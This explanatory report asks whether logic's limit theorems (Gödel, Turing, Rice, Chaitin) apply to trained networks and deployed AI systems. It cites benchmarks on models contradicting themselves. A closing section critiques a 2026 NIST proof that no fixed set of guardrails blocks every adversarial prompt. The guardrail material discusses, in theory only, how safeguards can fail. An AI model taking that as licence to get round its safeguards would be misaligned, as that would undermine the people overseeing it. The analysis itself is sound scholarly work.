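# Do limits proved for formal systems apply to trained AI systems?

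## What do the limit theorems of logic and computing say?

A limit theorem is a proof that no system of a stated kind can do a stated thing. The best-known ones come from logic and the theory of computing. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. H. G. Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs compute, and Gregory Chaitin later proved a theorem related to Gödel's about the shortest program that produces a given piece of data.

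These proofs are decades older than today's AI systems, but many authors now apply them to AI. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes from Gödel, Rice and related results that no algorithm for certifying the safety of a highly capable AI can be infallible, complete and practical to run all at once. In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Zhang (2026) hopes to find new foundations for cryptography in problems that no algorithm can solve, which AI could not solve either, because it runs on algorithms. Both papers make a transfer, which is a step from a limit theorem about one kind of system to a conclusion about an AI system. To judge a transfer, we need to know the theorem's exact hypotheses and have a fair idea of what the AI system is.

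### Formal systems and their properties

The mathematician David Hilbert wanted to make proof so exact that checking it would be purely mechanical. A formal system makes this possible. It consists of a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough that an algorithm can check whether a given text is a valid derivation. Logicians call the derivable statements the system's theorems.

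A toy example is a system whose only statements have the forms "n is odd" and "n is not odd", where n is a positive whole number. Its one axiom is "1 is odd". Its one rule allows the step from "n is odd" to "n + 2 is odd". Using the rule three times gives the theorem "7 is odd".

A system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. The toy system is consistent because none of its theorems contains the word "not". It is also sound, meaning that it never derives a false statement. Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. With "2 is odd" as an extra axiom, the system would derive the false statement "4 is odd" but remain consistent.

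A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it derives either that statement or its negation. The original toy system is incomplete, since it derives neither "4 is odd" nor "4 is not odd". Adding the axiom "2 is not odd" and a rule that leads from "n is not odd" to "n + 2 is not odd" is enough to make it complete. Gödel discovered that richer systems cannot be completed in this way.

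A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if a single algorithm always stops with the right answer, whichever case it receives. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example "Is n a power of 17?", which an algorithm can decide by repeatedly dividing n by 17 and checking whether the result is exactly 1. Any question about a finite list of cases is also decidable, because an algorithm can contain a table of the answers.

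A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes case but may run forever on a no case. One example is whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm that tries all combinations in turn soon finds x = 1, y = 1 for x² + y² = 2, but it never stops on x² + y² = 3. A person can see that the second equation has no solution, because the only squares no larger than 3 are 0 and 1, and two of these add up to at most 2. But no algorithm answers the question correctly for every polynomial equation. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. It follows that no algorithm can confirm every no case, because running it alongside the search until one of them stopped would decide the question.

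The theorems of a formal system are semi-decidable in this way. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) describes a program that writes out every string of characters in order of length, checks whether each one is a valid proof, and prints the theorem if it is. Every theorem is eventually printed. If a statement has not been printed yet, it may have no proof, or only a very long one.

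### Gödel's two theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the three hypotheses of the first incompleteness theorem for a formal system F.

- An algorithm can recognise the axioms of F, and so can list its theorems.
- F is consistent.
- F contains a small amount of arithmetic, or can translate it into its own terms. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is enough: seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication.

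Under these conditions, the language of F contains a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. J. Barkley Rosser proved this form of the theorem in 1936. Gödel's original proof needed a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency. His argument works if F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with property P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P.

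Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that facts about what F proves become facts of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves "G if and only if F has no proof of G". Suppose F did prove G. A calculation can check a proof, and F has enough arithmetic for that calculation, so F would also prove "F has a proof of G". By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and by the same equivalence G is true.

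The second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's own consistency. It needs slightly more arithmetic than the first, roughly Q with a restricted principle of induction. With this much arithmetic, F can formalize the argument of the last paragraph, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot. The theorem depends on how the consistency sentence is worded, because a version built on the artificial substitute for "provable" in Rosser's proof does have a proof in F.

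Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply only to systems that meet their hypotheses. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski showed the same for the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, and for elementary Euclidean geometry. A theory can therefore be useful without being subject to Gödel's theorems. The theorems also don't apply to inconsistent systems, but these are worthless because, under ordinary logic, every statement can be derived from a contradiction.

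The theorems also do not establish that some truths have no proof at all. Anyone can add G to F as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves G in one line. But if the larger system still meets the conditions, Gödel's argument guarantees that it has an unsettled sentence of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that logicians use the word "undecidable" in two senses. A sentence is undecidable in a particular system if that system neither proves nor disproves it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case in an infinite family. From here on, this report uses the word only in the second sense.

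### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing described an idealised computer, now called the Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary programming language can. Turing used them to show that Hilbert's decision problem has no solution, meaning that no algorithm can determine whether any given formula of logic is valid. The central problem is the halting problem: deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The proof that this problem is undecidable takes five steps.

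1. Every program is a finite text, so one can put all programs on a single numbered list, shortest first: P1, P2, P3 and so on.
2. Suppose there is a program H that takes any pair of numbers (i, n) and always stops. It outputs 1 if program number i halts on input n, and 0 if that program runs forever.
3. With H as a component, write a new program D. On input i, D runs H on the pair (i, i). If H outputs 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs 0, D stops.
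4. D is itself a program, so it stands somewhere on the list, say at number d.
5. Now run D on input d. If D halts on d, then H outputs 1 for (d, d), and D loops forever. If D runs forever on d, then H outputs 0, and D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case that contradicts whatever the system outputs about it. Georg Cantor invented the method to show that no list contains all the real numbers, and Gödel constructed his sentence G in a similar way.

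Halting is semi-decidable, since running a program will confirm that it stops if it does. The difficulty is recognising programs that never stop. Some are easy to recognise, such as a program stuck on one instruction, but others are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries nobody could tell whether it would halt, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

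That example also shows that the halting theorem does not rule out a correct algorithm for a single program. Keller (2006), in *Notes on Effective Computability*, stresses that decidability concerns whole families of tasks, which one algorithm must handle uniformly, and never a single task with a yes-or-no answer. An algorithm that simply prints "no" was always correct for the Fermat program, even when mathematicians did not yet know that it was.

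The halting problem can be undecidable even for a single fixed program, if its inputs and memory are unlimited. Turing described a universal machine, which takes the number of any program along with an input and runs that program on the input. An algorithm that could decide which inputs make this machine halt would also solve the halting problem for all programs, so no such algorithm exists.

Bédard explains how incompleteness follows from the halting problem. Suppose a sound formal system could prove, of every program that runs forever, that it does. An algorithm could then decide whether any given program halts by running it while listing the system's theorems, until either the program stopped or a proof that it never stops appeared. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so for every sound formal system, some program runs forever but the system cannot prove that it does.

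Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to many other questions about programs. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* lists practical examples, such as whether a program always returns an output or whether it adds correctly.

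The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding the property could also be used to decide whether programs halt. Suppose an algorithm could recognise every program that adds one to its input. To find out whether program P halts on input j, we could write a small program that takes a number n, runs P on j, ignores the result, and then outputs n + 1. This small program adds one to its input if P halts on j, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. Applying the algorithm to the small program would therefore reveal whether P halts on j.

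Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written or how long it takes to run. Keller gives the example of "has fewer than 100 states", a property outside the theorem that anyone can check by counting. Whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input is also decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and see.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

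The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. One has to fix a programming language first, but the choice matters little. A program in one language becomes a program in another with the addition of an interpreter, and the interpreter has the same length for all strings. (Some authors, Bédard among them, write C(x) for this quantity and keep K(x) for a close variant in which each program must mark its own end.)

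A short loop can print a string of a million ones. The only other thing the program needs is the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits in binary, so the string's complexity is about 20 bits plus a constant for the loop. For a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin, a program can always quote the string in full, which takes slightly more than a million bits. A much shorter program is very unlikely to exist, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits. Fewer than one string in 2^k therefore has a complexity below n − k. With k = 20, the chance that the coin-toss string has a program shorter than 999,980 bits is less than one in a million.

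No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but Zhang explains that a shorter program may still be running, and waiting longer does not always reveal whether it will ever print x.

Chaitin's theorem extends this difficulty to proof. It makes the usual assumptions, as in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), that the formal system is consistent, contains Q, and has theorems that an algorithm can list. For every such system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any particular string x, even though all but finitely many strings have a complexity greater than L. Chaitin's argument is a rigorous version of Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number that no short phrase can define".

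The size of L depends on the programming language as well as the system, so it is a poor measure of the system's power. A rough estimate in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts L below 100,000 for most natural choices. The complexity of the million coin tosses is almost certainly far above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor standard set theory can prove that it is.

### Trained networks and deployed systems

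A neural network is a large arithmetical formula that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with examples and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A trained network is one whose weights come from data and no longer change.

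A language model takes as input a text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses.

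Suppose the text so far is "The number 7 is", and only three tokens are possible: "odd" with score 2, "prime" with score 1 and "even" with score 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "odd" approaches 100 percent. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the network produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. Models that "reason" before they answer use the same loop to write out intermediate steps, and each new token requires another run of the network.

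People use a deployed system, which includes the trained network, its sampling method, its context (the instructions and documents in front of it), its tools, its memory and any human correction. The additions to the network can greatly affect the results. A network that makes mistakes in long multiplication may have access to a calculator. One that writes faulty proofs may send them to a checker, a program that accepts a statement only with a valid proof, and try again after each rejection. A file of notes can carry information from one session to the next, and a person may read the result and send it back.

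A trained network does not appear to be a formal system. The toy system above derives "7 is odd" and can never derive the opposite. The network in the example, at temperature 1, prints "even" about 9 times in 100. It has no axioms, and nothing in its construction distinguishes statements it has derived from those it has merely printed. We have to define what counts as asserting a statement before we can call the network consistent or complete.

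The other difference is size. Gödel's theorems concern everything that a system can derive, with no cap on the length of a proof. The results of Turing and Rice concern a single algorithm that must be right about infinitely many cases. Zhang writes that such limits "concern guarantees across all inputs or within a specified proof system". A trained network has finitely many weights and, in ordinary use, a maximum input length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is a finite number but far more than any computer could try. If the rule for picking tokens is fixed and the output length is limited, it is decidable whether the network ever prints a given sentence on those inputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a safety property of one fixed finite structure is decidable, though checking it may take an impractical amount of computation in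 the worst case. The position is less clear for a deployed system that can write and run programs with outside memory, because those programs need not have any such limit.

The standard of success also differs. Each of these theorems is a worst-case result, which describes the hardest inputs but not how common they are. The proof needs only one program on which a supposed halting predictor fails to refute it, whereas people judge a network by how often it errs on the inputs it receives. A network that correctly predicted halting for 999 out of every 1,000 programs that programmers actually write would be very useful and would not contradict Turing's proof.

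## When does such a theorem apply to a trained network?

Applying a limit theorem to an AI system requires showing that the system meets the theorem's hypotheses. Authors sometimes assume this without showing it. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) associates a theory with each model in a growing series. It assumes that each theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that an algorithm can list. By Gödel's theorem, each theory then has a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove. These assumptions are normal in logic, where people choose the axioms. For a generative model, someone has to show that it has such a theory and that it answers logical questions only by proof in that theory.

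A transfer may depend on any of these conditions:

- The system is a fixed computable procedure.
- Some of its outputs count as its assertions.
- Those assertions are consistent, or even sound.
- They include enough arithmetic, and everything that follows logically from them.
- The system has no limit on input, memory or time.
- It does not revise itself, learn or receive outside help.
- The claim about it covers an infinite family of cases.

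Gödel's theorems need nearly all of these conditions. Turing's and Rice's need fewer, and which ones they need depends on whether the AI system is answering questions about programs or is itself the program in question.

### A fixed computable procedure

A trained network is a fixed formula that a computer evaluates with numbers of limited precision, so it is a computable procedure. The sampling program adds random choices, but these usually come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces the same random-looking numbers whenever it starts from the same value. A Turing machine can simulate both the network and this kind of sampling.

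True randomness would not remove the limits either. Suppose a program that tossed real coins answered every halting question correctly with probability above one half. An ordinary algorithm could simulate every possible sequence of tosses, add up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" separately, and return whichever answer's total passed one half. That algorithm would decide the halting problem, so no such program exists.

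A deployed system changes more than the network inside it. Companies replace the network behind a product, a search tool returns different pages on different days, and users type in corrections. Anyone applying such a theorem to a deployed system therefore has to specify a version, a set of tools and a period of use.

### Machine states and assertions

A popular shortcut is to argue that every program is a formal system, so Gödel's theorems must apply to every program. The premise is true in the sense that a machine's starting state can be treated as an axiom and its instructions as rules of derivation. The theorems are then statements such as "after step 40, memory cell 12 contains a 7". This system is consistent as long as the hardware works, because a machine is never in two different states at the same step.

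But its theorems are all about the machine. When the network in the last section prints "even" after "The number 7 is", the matching theorem is "the machine prints 'even' at this step", which is true although 7 is odd. A program can carry out every instruction correctly and still print only false statements. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, makes the same distinction with chess. The rules guarantee that two pieces never stand on the same square after a legal move, but players can still make mistakes.

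To get a formal system from a language model's output, we need a rule for which sentences count as its claims. We could count every sentence it prints, but that would include fiction, quotations and abandoned steps of reasoning. We could count only its most probable answer to the question "Is this true?", or only the statements that a checker has accepted. These rules give different results. The toy network's claims include both "7 is odd" and "7 is even" under the first rule, but only "7 is odd" under the second.

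Philosophers still disagree about whether a language model can assert anything, as Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Assertion and Belief*. On the usual account, people who assert something present themselves as believing it. That is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd as a claim but is harmless when someone reads it aloud from a worksheet. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models such sentences. When the speaker was reading aloud rather than making a sincere statement, the share of "makes sense" answers was higher by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first, and by 40 points if they did not. So the models can tell an assertion from a recitation in someone else's speech. However, the situations in which a model would use such a sentence itself did not match those it attributed to a speaker who used it. A model's knowledge of the rules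 of assertion is therefore not good evidence that its own outputs follow them.

Turing's theorem requires much less. To apply it to an AI system that answers halting questions, we only have to agree which outputs mean "yes" and which mean "no".

### Infallibility

Gödel's first theorem applies only to consistent systems. Charlesworth uses this to argue that the theorem does not apply to actual human thinking. It would apply only if people were infallible and reasoned solely by formal rules, and experiments in cognitive science contradict both assumptions. In a formal system of this kind, two contradictory assertions would be enough to prove that 0 = 1. People and language models do not work out all the consequences of what they have said, so a mistake in a sum does not lead them to accept every arithmetical statement.

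Turing made a related point in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947). He imagined a critic objecting that no machine can separate the provable formulas of certain logical systems from the unprovable ones, so any machine built for this must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could occasionally give a wrong answer instead of none, just as mathematicians blunder when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no pretence of being infallible. Such a machine still does not decide the halting problem, but Turing held that intelligence does not require it to.

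Charlesworth also offers the COAT Theorem, which does not assume infallibility. It covers any agent whose inputs and outputs can be coded as numbers. The agent receives no outside help, and only its first answer counts. If a Turing machine can simulate the agent, there is a particular program for which the agent cannot correctly answer whether the program halts.

The argument adapts Turing's proof. We use the simulation to construct a program D that runs the simulated agent on the question "Does D halt?" and then does the opposite of the answer, so either answer is wrong. (A standard technique lets programs refer to their own text.) If the agent never answers, D waits forever, and the agent has missed that D never halts. The argument holds even if the agent contradicts itself on every other question.

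This transfer succeeds for a trained network, but the result is weak. Charlesworth accepts that the theorem also holds for a rock, which never gives an answer. And a network may fail on D for a much simpler reason than the diagonal argument, because D contains all the network's weights and may be too long to read. At 8 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 800 billion bits, while a context of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 million. Unless the weights have a far shorter description, D is nearly 50,000 times too long. A deployed system could read D from a file in pieces, but then D would have to simulate the rest of that system too.

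### Inference and arithmetic

The theorems of a formal system include everything that follows from its axioms, however long the statement or its proof. From "7 is odd" it follows that 7 is odd or 8 is odd, that 7 is odd or 8 is odd or 9 is odd, and so on without end. A model with limited output length can print only finitely many of these. People are limited too, and Charlesworth points out that a system as strong as ordinary arithmetic has theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for any brain.

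We can repair this by treating everything the model would ever assert as a list of axioms and adding whatever follows from them logically. The list is finite, so an algorithm can recognise its members. The axioms of Robinson arithmetic are elementary facts such as "adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged", and a current model will readily affirm them. If the list is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to it, and there is an arithmetical sentence that the model's assertions neither prove nor disprove. But its consistency is doubtful, because the list covers the model's answers to every possible input, and a single contradiction among them would make every sentence follow.

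The arithmetic condition matters more for Gödel's second theorem. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) studies "self-justifying" systems, which can prove a version of their own consistency. They can typically do this because they are too weak to prove that every pair of numbers has a product. That weakness is a poor reason to exempt a language model from Gödel's theorem, since people expect the model to multiply.

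A checker can satisfy these conditions by design. Suppose a deployed system searches for proofs and we count only the statements that its checker accepts. Those statements are all theorems of the checker's formal system. If that formal system is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem there are sentences it can neither prove nor refute, and the checker will never accept them. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so the same limit applies to a person who uses the same checker.

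### How often models contradict themselves

People can measure whether an ordinary language model's claims are consistent. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logical questions and four reformulations of each, 1,750 questions in all. One question was whether cats are mammals, and one of its reformulations was whether it is NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A model passed a group of five only if it answered all five correctly.

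In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but passed only 60.3 percent of the groups. The larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 89.4 percent, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, passed 96.9 percent. Rewording a question in the passive voice caused little trouble. GPT-5.4-mini did worst when the rewording replaced "if P then Q" with the equivalent "if not Q then not P".

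Some failed groups contain no contradiction. With its reasoning setting turned up, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and it was wrong each time. In most of these cases, the model failed to accept a conclusion that followed from the premises. This is evidence that its assertions are not closed under inference, and less clear evidence that they are inconsistent. With this category of questions excluded, the same model passed 97.7 percent of the groups.

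Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether more recent models' probability judgments fit together. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a news source is careful, and thinks its report is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 40 percent likely if it is careless. These answers imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70 percent, that the report is true. Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another, and compared the implied probability with the one the model gave directly.

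On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For the small Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap averaged the equivalent of about 9 points near the middle of the scale. Some of this was noise from the wording of the question. Potash repeated items in three wordings and found four models with a discrepancy that noise could not explain, including a small one for GPT-6.1 Sol. The average gap almost disappeared in simple artificial problems that supplied every number. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gaps were much larger when the question concerned a claim with several linked parts and described the evidence only in words. DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent discrepancies even on some questions that stated every number.

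Spotting a contradiction in someone else's text is a different skill. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models 380 contradictory descriptions of where imaginary objects are. OpenAI's o4-mini detected the contradiction in 99 percent of them, but the older GPT-4o detected it in only 15 percent.

These figures suggest that better models contradict themselves less, perhaps much less. But Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with no contradictions at all, and testing a model on a sample of questions can reveal contradictions but cannot prove there are none. The usual training methods do not aim for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that contradictions persist because developers specify and evaluate a model's behaviour one output at a time. They propose training models directly for agreement between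 answers, which could make contradictions rarer still.

### Limits on memory and time

A language model with a maximum context length is a finite machine. Suppose the sampling program always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest token when the context is full. Each context then determines the next. There are finitely many possible contexts, so a run that never stops must eventually repeat one, and from then on it loops. An algorithm can therefore decide whether any run of this machine stops by following it until it stops or repeats a context. In the worst case, though, no real computer could finish this procedure.

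The halting theorem does not apply when the program being asked about is a network with a limited context. If the network is instead deciding whether other programs halt, the limit does not help it. It cannot decide halting for all programs because it cannot read a program longer than its context. A pocket calculator fails for the same reason, and showing this does not require a diagonal argument. Other proofs, covered in a later section, give much tighter bounds on what a network can compute in a single pass.

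A finite network may need only an unlimited external memory to match a Turing machine, whose table of rules is also finite. Turing tried something like this by hand in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He let a machine with a mostly blank table of rules fill the gaps at random, then used "pleasure" and "pain" signals to make entries permanent or erase them. After adding an external memory, he trained the machine into a universal one, though he was a little disappointed that the procedure was so unlike teaching a child. Its main memory had 2^32 binary digits, about half a gigabyte, so it was universal only for computations that fit into that space.

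In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans proved a similar result for a large language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM. He connected it to an external read-write memory and showed that together they could simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to the model's weights. A universal machine can have a very short table of rules, so he could check the model's response to every prompt that the simulation used. If the memory can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide, for all possible memory contents, whether such a system will stop.

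The proof depends on carefully designed prompts and a correct response at every step. If a model got one step in 10,000 wrong, it would have a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000. Most deployed systems avoid this problem by writing an ordinary program and having a computer run it, but then the programming language already provides the universality without the network.

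A model writing a single chat reply is accurately described as a finite machine. An agent that works for days with files and code is closer to a Turing machine, in the same sense that a laptop is. A laptop's memory is finite, but it is so large compared with most tasks that treating it as unlimited is useful. Operators also tend to limit an agent's time or spending, and a system with a time limit always stops.

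### Revision, learning and outside help

A system that rewrites its own instructions is still subject to theorems about fixed procedures, for a reason Turing gave in *Intelligent Machinery*. An abstract machine consists of the rule that leads from each possible state to the next, and that rule cannot change over time. If a program alters instructions stored in its memory, it changes the machine's state, not the rule. The same is true of a deployed system that saves notes, or even retrains its network on its own outputs, provided that a fixed algorithm controls the whole process.

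Turing treated outside interference differently, writing that each intervention probably turns the machine into a different one. He added that people receive such interference almost constantly and resemble a machine without it only when they concentrate. A deployed system that receives corrections from users and new data from the web is in a similar position. A theorem may apply to it between two corrections but not over its whole deployment.

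A system that retracts claims raises a separate problem, even if nobody interferes with it. A formal system never retracts a theorem, and Gödel's proof requires an algorithm that can list all the theorems. In *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, Jeroslow (1975) studied systems that can retract claims. In Hájek's (1977) version, from *Experimental logics and Π30 theories*, an experimental logic is a mechanical rule that determines which statements a reasoner accepts at each moment. A statement is recurring if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many moments, and stable if it is accepted at every moment from some point on. If every recurring statement is stable, the logic is convergent, and its stable statements count as its theorems.

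Suppose a reasoner starts by accepting "program P never halts" for every program P. It runs all the programs side by side and withdraws the statement about any program that stops. It revises its claim about each program at most once, and the statements it keeps forever are exactly the true ones. No algorithm can list those truths, because doing so would solve the halting problem. Nobody can tell which of the reasoner's current claims it will later withdraw, so the reasoner has not solved the halting problem either.

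So a reasoner that retracts claims can fall outside the standard hypotheses of Gödel's theorem, but it may still be incomplete. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* presents Jeroslow's extension of the theorem to convergent experimental logics. If such a logic is consistent, contains the standard Peano axioms for arithmetic and is closed under logical inference, it lacks some true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a calculation can check any given number. The reasoner in the example avoids this result only because it accepts statements about halting without accepting all their consequences.

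Language models do retract claims, but we have no reason to expect them to converge. If we ask the toy network about the number 7 forever at temperature 1, it will almost certainly keep printing both "odd" and "even" without settling on either. A deployed system may accept a correction in one conversation and repeat the mistake in the next. Hájek also notes that Jeroslow assumed that every change of axioms has a mechanical cause, which is hard to establish when the corrections come from people. In *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, Kaså (2017) uses experimental logics to examine the old dispute over whether the human mind is a machine. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that it is not.

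### The theorems and their conditions

The remaining condition is that the claim must cover infinitely many cases. Turing's theorem refutes the claim that a model can tell whether any given program halts, but only a test of the model can settle whether it can do this for a particular set of 500 programs.

The table compares the conditions with the theorems. Chaitin's theorem shares a column with Gödel's because it has the same hypotheses.

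| Condition | Gödel and Chaitin | Turing and Rice, if the AI answers the questions | Turing and Rice, if the questions are about the AI | Does a deployed system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed computable procedure | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes, for one version with a record of its random choices and inputs |
| Some outputs count as assertions | Needed | Needed, as yes-or-no answers | Not needed | Only under a stated rule |
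| Assertions are consistent | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not in ordinary use; yes for statements a checker accepts, if the checker's formal system is consistent |
| Enough arithmetic and closure under inference | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No, though a checker's formal system can meet it |
| No limit on input, memory or time | Needed, for proofs of any length | Not needed, since a limited machine also fails | Needed | No, but a useful idealisation for long tasks with tools |
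| No revision, learning or outside help | Needed, though Jeroslow allows some retractions | No outside help; revision by a fixed algorithm makes no difference | No outside help; revision by a fixed algorithm makes no difference | Between corrections, but not over its whole period of use |
| Claim covers an infinite family | Needed | Needed | Needed | Depends on the claim |

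## Did the 2026 NIST proof establish a limit on AI reasoning?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every harmful prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep a system from producing forbidden content. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gödel's theorem to the prompts people type into chatbots. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The abstract also mentions a proof of "cognitive reasoning limitations of AI systems".

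Both results rest on Chaitin's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which dates from the 1970s. That theorem limits any fixed, sound proof checker, but it does not support the conclusion about guardrails. Vassilev's versions for systems with a maximum prompt length are false as he states them.

### The four theorems

Vassilev starts from a policy that an organisation sets for its AI system, blocking some prompts and allowing the rest. He uses "checker" for everything that enforces the policy, including filters on training data, safety classifiers and monitoring. In the formal part of the paper, a checker C takes a statement T and a candidate proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof of it that C can verify.

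His four main theorems have the same form: for any checker C, there is a true statement T such that no p gives C(T, p) = 1. The theorems differ in which prompts T is about.

| Theorem | Prompts that the truths concern | Length of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Those the policy blocks | Unlimited |
| 3 | Those the policy blocks | Limited by the context window |
| 4 | All prompts | Unlimited |
| 5 | All prompts | Limited by the context window |

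Vassilev concludes from Theorems 2 and 3 that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt, meaning a prompt written to make a system break its policy. In NIST's announcement, he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". He concludes from Theorems 4 and 5 that there are truths AI systems will never be able to prove. He applies these conclusions to every kind of AI, present and future, because every kind works by computation.

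The trade press treated the matter as settled, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Searches of the web, the news and preprints up to December 2026 found no published criticism of the proof or reply to it, so the objections below are new analysis.

### Chaitin's proof

The true statements in the proof have the form "K(x) is greater than n", which means every program that outputs the string x is longer than n bits. The argument uses a fixed checker that never accepts a false statement and the following search program.

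1. Set i to 1.
2. For every string x and every candidate proof p of at most i bits, run the checker on the statement "K(x) is greater than n" with the proof p.
3. If the checker accepts, print x and stop.
4. If it accepts none of them, add 1 to i and return to step 2.

Most of this program is the same for every n. Suppose that part, which includes the checker, takes 10,000 bits. If n is 1,000,000, storing n takes another 20 bits, so the whole program is 10,020 bits long.

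Suppose the program stops and prints some string x. A program of 10,020 bits has then output x, so K(x) is at most 10,020. But the program prints x only after the checker has accepted a proof that K(x) is greater than 1,000,000. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so the program must run forever. The checker therefore never accepts a proof that a particular string has complexity above 1,000,000. Yet all but finitely many strings do, because there are only finitely many programs of up to 1,000,000 bits and each outputs at most one string.

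The contradiction arises only when n is at least the length of the search program in bits. With n = 500, the program would be 10,009 bits long, and it could print a string of complexity 600 without contradiction. The limit is about 10,014 bits in this example and is higher for a checker with a longer description.

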